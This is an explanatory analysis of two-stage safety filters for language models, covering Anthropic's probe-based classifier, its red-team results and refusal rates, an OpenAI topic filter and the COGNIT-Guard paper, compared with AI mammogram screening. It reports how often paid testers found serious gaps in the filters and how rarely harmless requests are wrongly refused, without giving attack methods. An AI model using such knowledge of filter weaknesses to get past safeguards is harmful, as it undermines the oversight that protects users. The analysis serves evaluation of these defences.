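The probe costs almost nothing, because the language model has to compute the activations anyway. An earlier two-stage version used a separate small model as its first stage. That model cost about a third as much per exchange as the second stage and passed on 10% of traffic. The new probe passes on 5.5%. If one second-stage check costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

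$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43 \quad \text{before, and about} \quad 0.055 \quad \text{now},$$

which gives the eightfold saving in the paper. Anthropic's larger figure, a fortyfold saving, is relative to a filter that ran one big classifier on everything. Part of that came from a newer classifier and more efficient software, which would have saved money without a second stage.

#### Refusals and misses

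Anthropic ran the filter on real traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored requests but did not block any. It would have refused 0.05% of them. Some of those may have deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%. One group could still be wrongly refused much more often than this average. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other classifiers did.

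Anthropic looked for misses by paying people to try to get past the filter. The table shows how many serious gaps they found. A gap is serious if a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter | Relative cost | Requests refused | Test attempts | Serious gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
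| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last filter the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If it had been no better than the previous generation, testers would have found on average about 3.7 serious gaps in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but repeated attempts by the same person are not. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The evidence that the filter needs less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

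None of these figures is a miss rate for real traffic. The closest comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded attempts by paid testers, in which the best probe, used alone on an older model, let through about 1.4%. People who actually want harmful help may ask for it differently than paid testers do.

### Starting with the topic

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's filter is a fast classifier that determines whether content concerns biology at all. Only content on such high-risk topics goes to a second check, which uses more compute. They don't report the filter's compute use, refusal rate or miss rate.

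A topic filter has an advantage as a trigger because it doesn't have to judge whether a request is harmful. A dangerous question in innocent wording can still reach the slow stage as long as it is recognisably about biology. But the filter also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the slow stage, which takes more computation. As in any cascade, the second stage cannot recover a harmful request that the first one misses.

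### COGNIT-Guard and the 0.70 threshold

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter that screens questions in Chinese before they reach a language model. The filter uses a plain acceptance threshold, and the paper reports the delay at each stage. Screening is difficult because a legitimate question about criminal law can contain the same alarming words as a real violation.

The fast stage compares the words of a message with known examples and applies a set of decision trees on an ordinary processor. If its confidence is at least 0.70, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, a version of Laya, the model family from the Doom study, classifies the message on a specialised chip.

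| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Fast stage | 38.91 ms |
| Passing the message on | 28.80 ms |
| Slow stage | 21.77 ms |
| Total for a message handed over | 89.48 ms |

The "slow" stage itself runs faster than the fast one. Sending every message straight to the chip would take about 51 ms, assuming the same transfer time, while the two-stage system averages 41.63 ms. The two-stage design therefore saves about 9 ms on average but makes doubtful messages wait almost 40 ms longer.

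The paper's headline accuracy of 98.85% belongs to the slow model alone. Chen also calculated what the combination would achieve on 635 test messages at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Handed over | Right answers | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (fast stage only) | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
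| 1.00 (slow stage only) | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the system handed over about 53 messages and gained one correct answer. Nearly all the benefit appears between 0.70 and 0.80. Chen properly chose 0.70 on separate validation data, but it seems to have been a poor choice for these messages. The fast stage's confidence was also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.11%.

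In the live test, 129 of 130 messages were classified correctly and 7 were handed over. This looks better than the 97.32%, but one error in 130 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Neither stage classified unfamiliar questions well. On 2,100 questions from a general safety benchmark, the fast stage was right 53.29% of the time. The slow stage reached 56.81%, or 65.05% after additional training on general questions. About 67% of the benchmark's questions were safe, so a filter that called everything safe would have scored higher than either stage, even after the additional training. Passing doubtful messages to the slow stage helps little when they differ this much from its training data.

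### Learning about the cases nobody reviewed

The two fields differ most in what happens after the system lets a case through. The table shows figures for MASAI's AI group and Anthropic's month of shadow traffic, each scaled to 100,000 cases.

| Per 100,000 cases | MASAI | Anthropic's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for the fuller check | about 7,200 | 5,500 |
| Final alarms | about 2,100 women called back | 50 requests refused |
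| Alarms that were right | about 640 cancers | not reported |
| Misses that came to light later | about 155 interval cancers | not reported |

A tumour missed on a mammogram usually becomes known without a deliberate search. It grows, the woman sees a doctor, and a registry records the diagnosis. This information is imprecise and can be up to two years late, but it covers women whom the software rated low-risk as well as those it rated high-risk.

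Safety filters have no such registry. Somebody who got a harmful answer has no reason to report it, and its consequences, if any, may never be traced to the conversation. Random audits of accepted exchanges could supply some of the missing data, but they would have to be huge because harmful exchanges are so rare. If one accepted exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a reviewer would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Paid testers find gaps in a filter more efficiently, but they can't show how often real users get harmful answers through those gaps.

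The choice of ground truth also affects comparisons within medicine. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews studies of software that reads mammograms. In studies that counted only cancers found at screening, 0.64% to 0.71% of the mammograms showed cancer. In studies that also counted interval cancers, the range was 0.71% to 1.22%. The same program can look more accurate in one study than in another only because researchers counted fewer of the cancers it missed.

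### No deadline for the slow stage

Neither field has tested decisions that must be right within a fraction of a second. A woman being screened can wait days for a second reading, and calling her back is a safe default, though an unpleasant one. A filter can hold a message or stop an answer halfway. Waiting removes no options in either case, whereas a car may lose its last chance to manoeuvre safely while the slow stage is still running.

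COGNIT-Guard comes closest to what a car needs, since it works in tens of milliseconds and has an explicit time limit, but that limit applies to the average delay. The average of 41.63 ms meets the 50 ms that Chen gives as a typical requirement, while the seven messages that went to the slow stage took about 89 ms each. A filter's users would hardly notice the extra delay. A car, however, has to meet the limit in every case, especially the doubtful ones.
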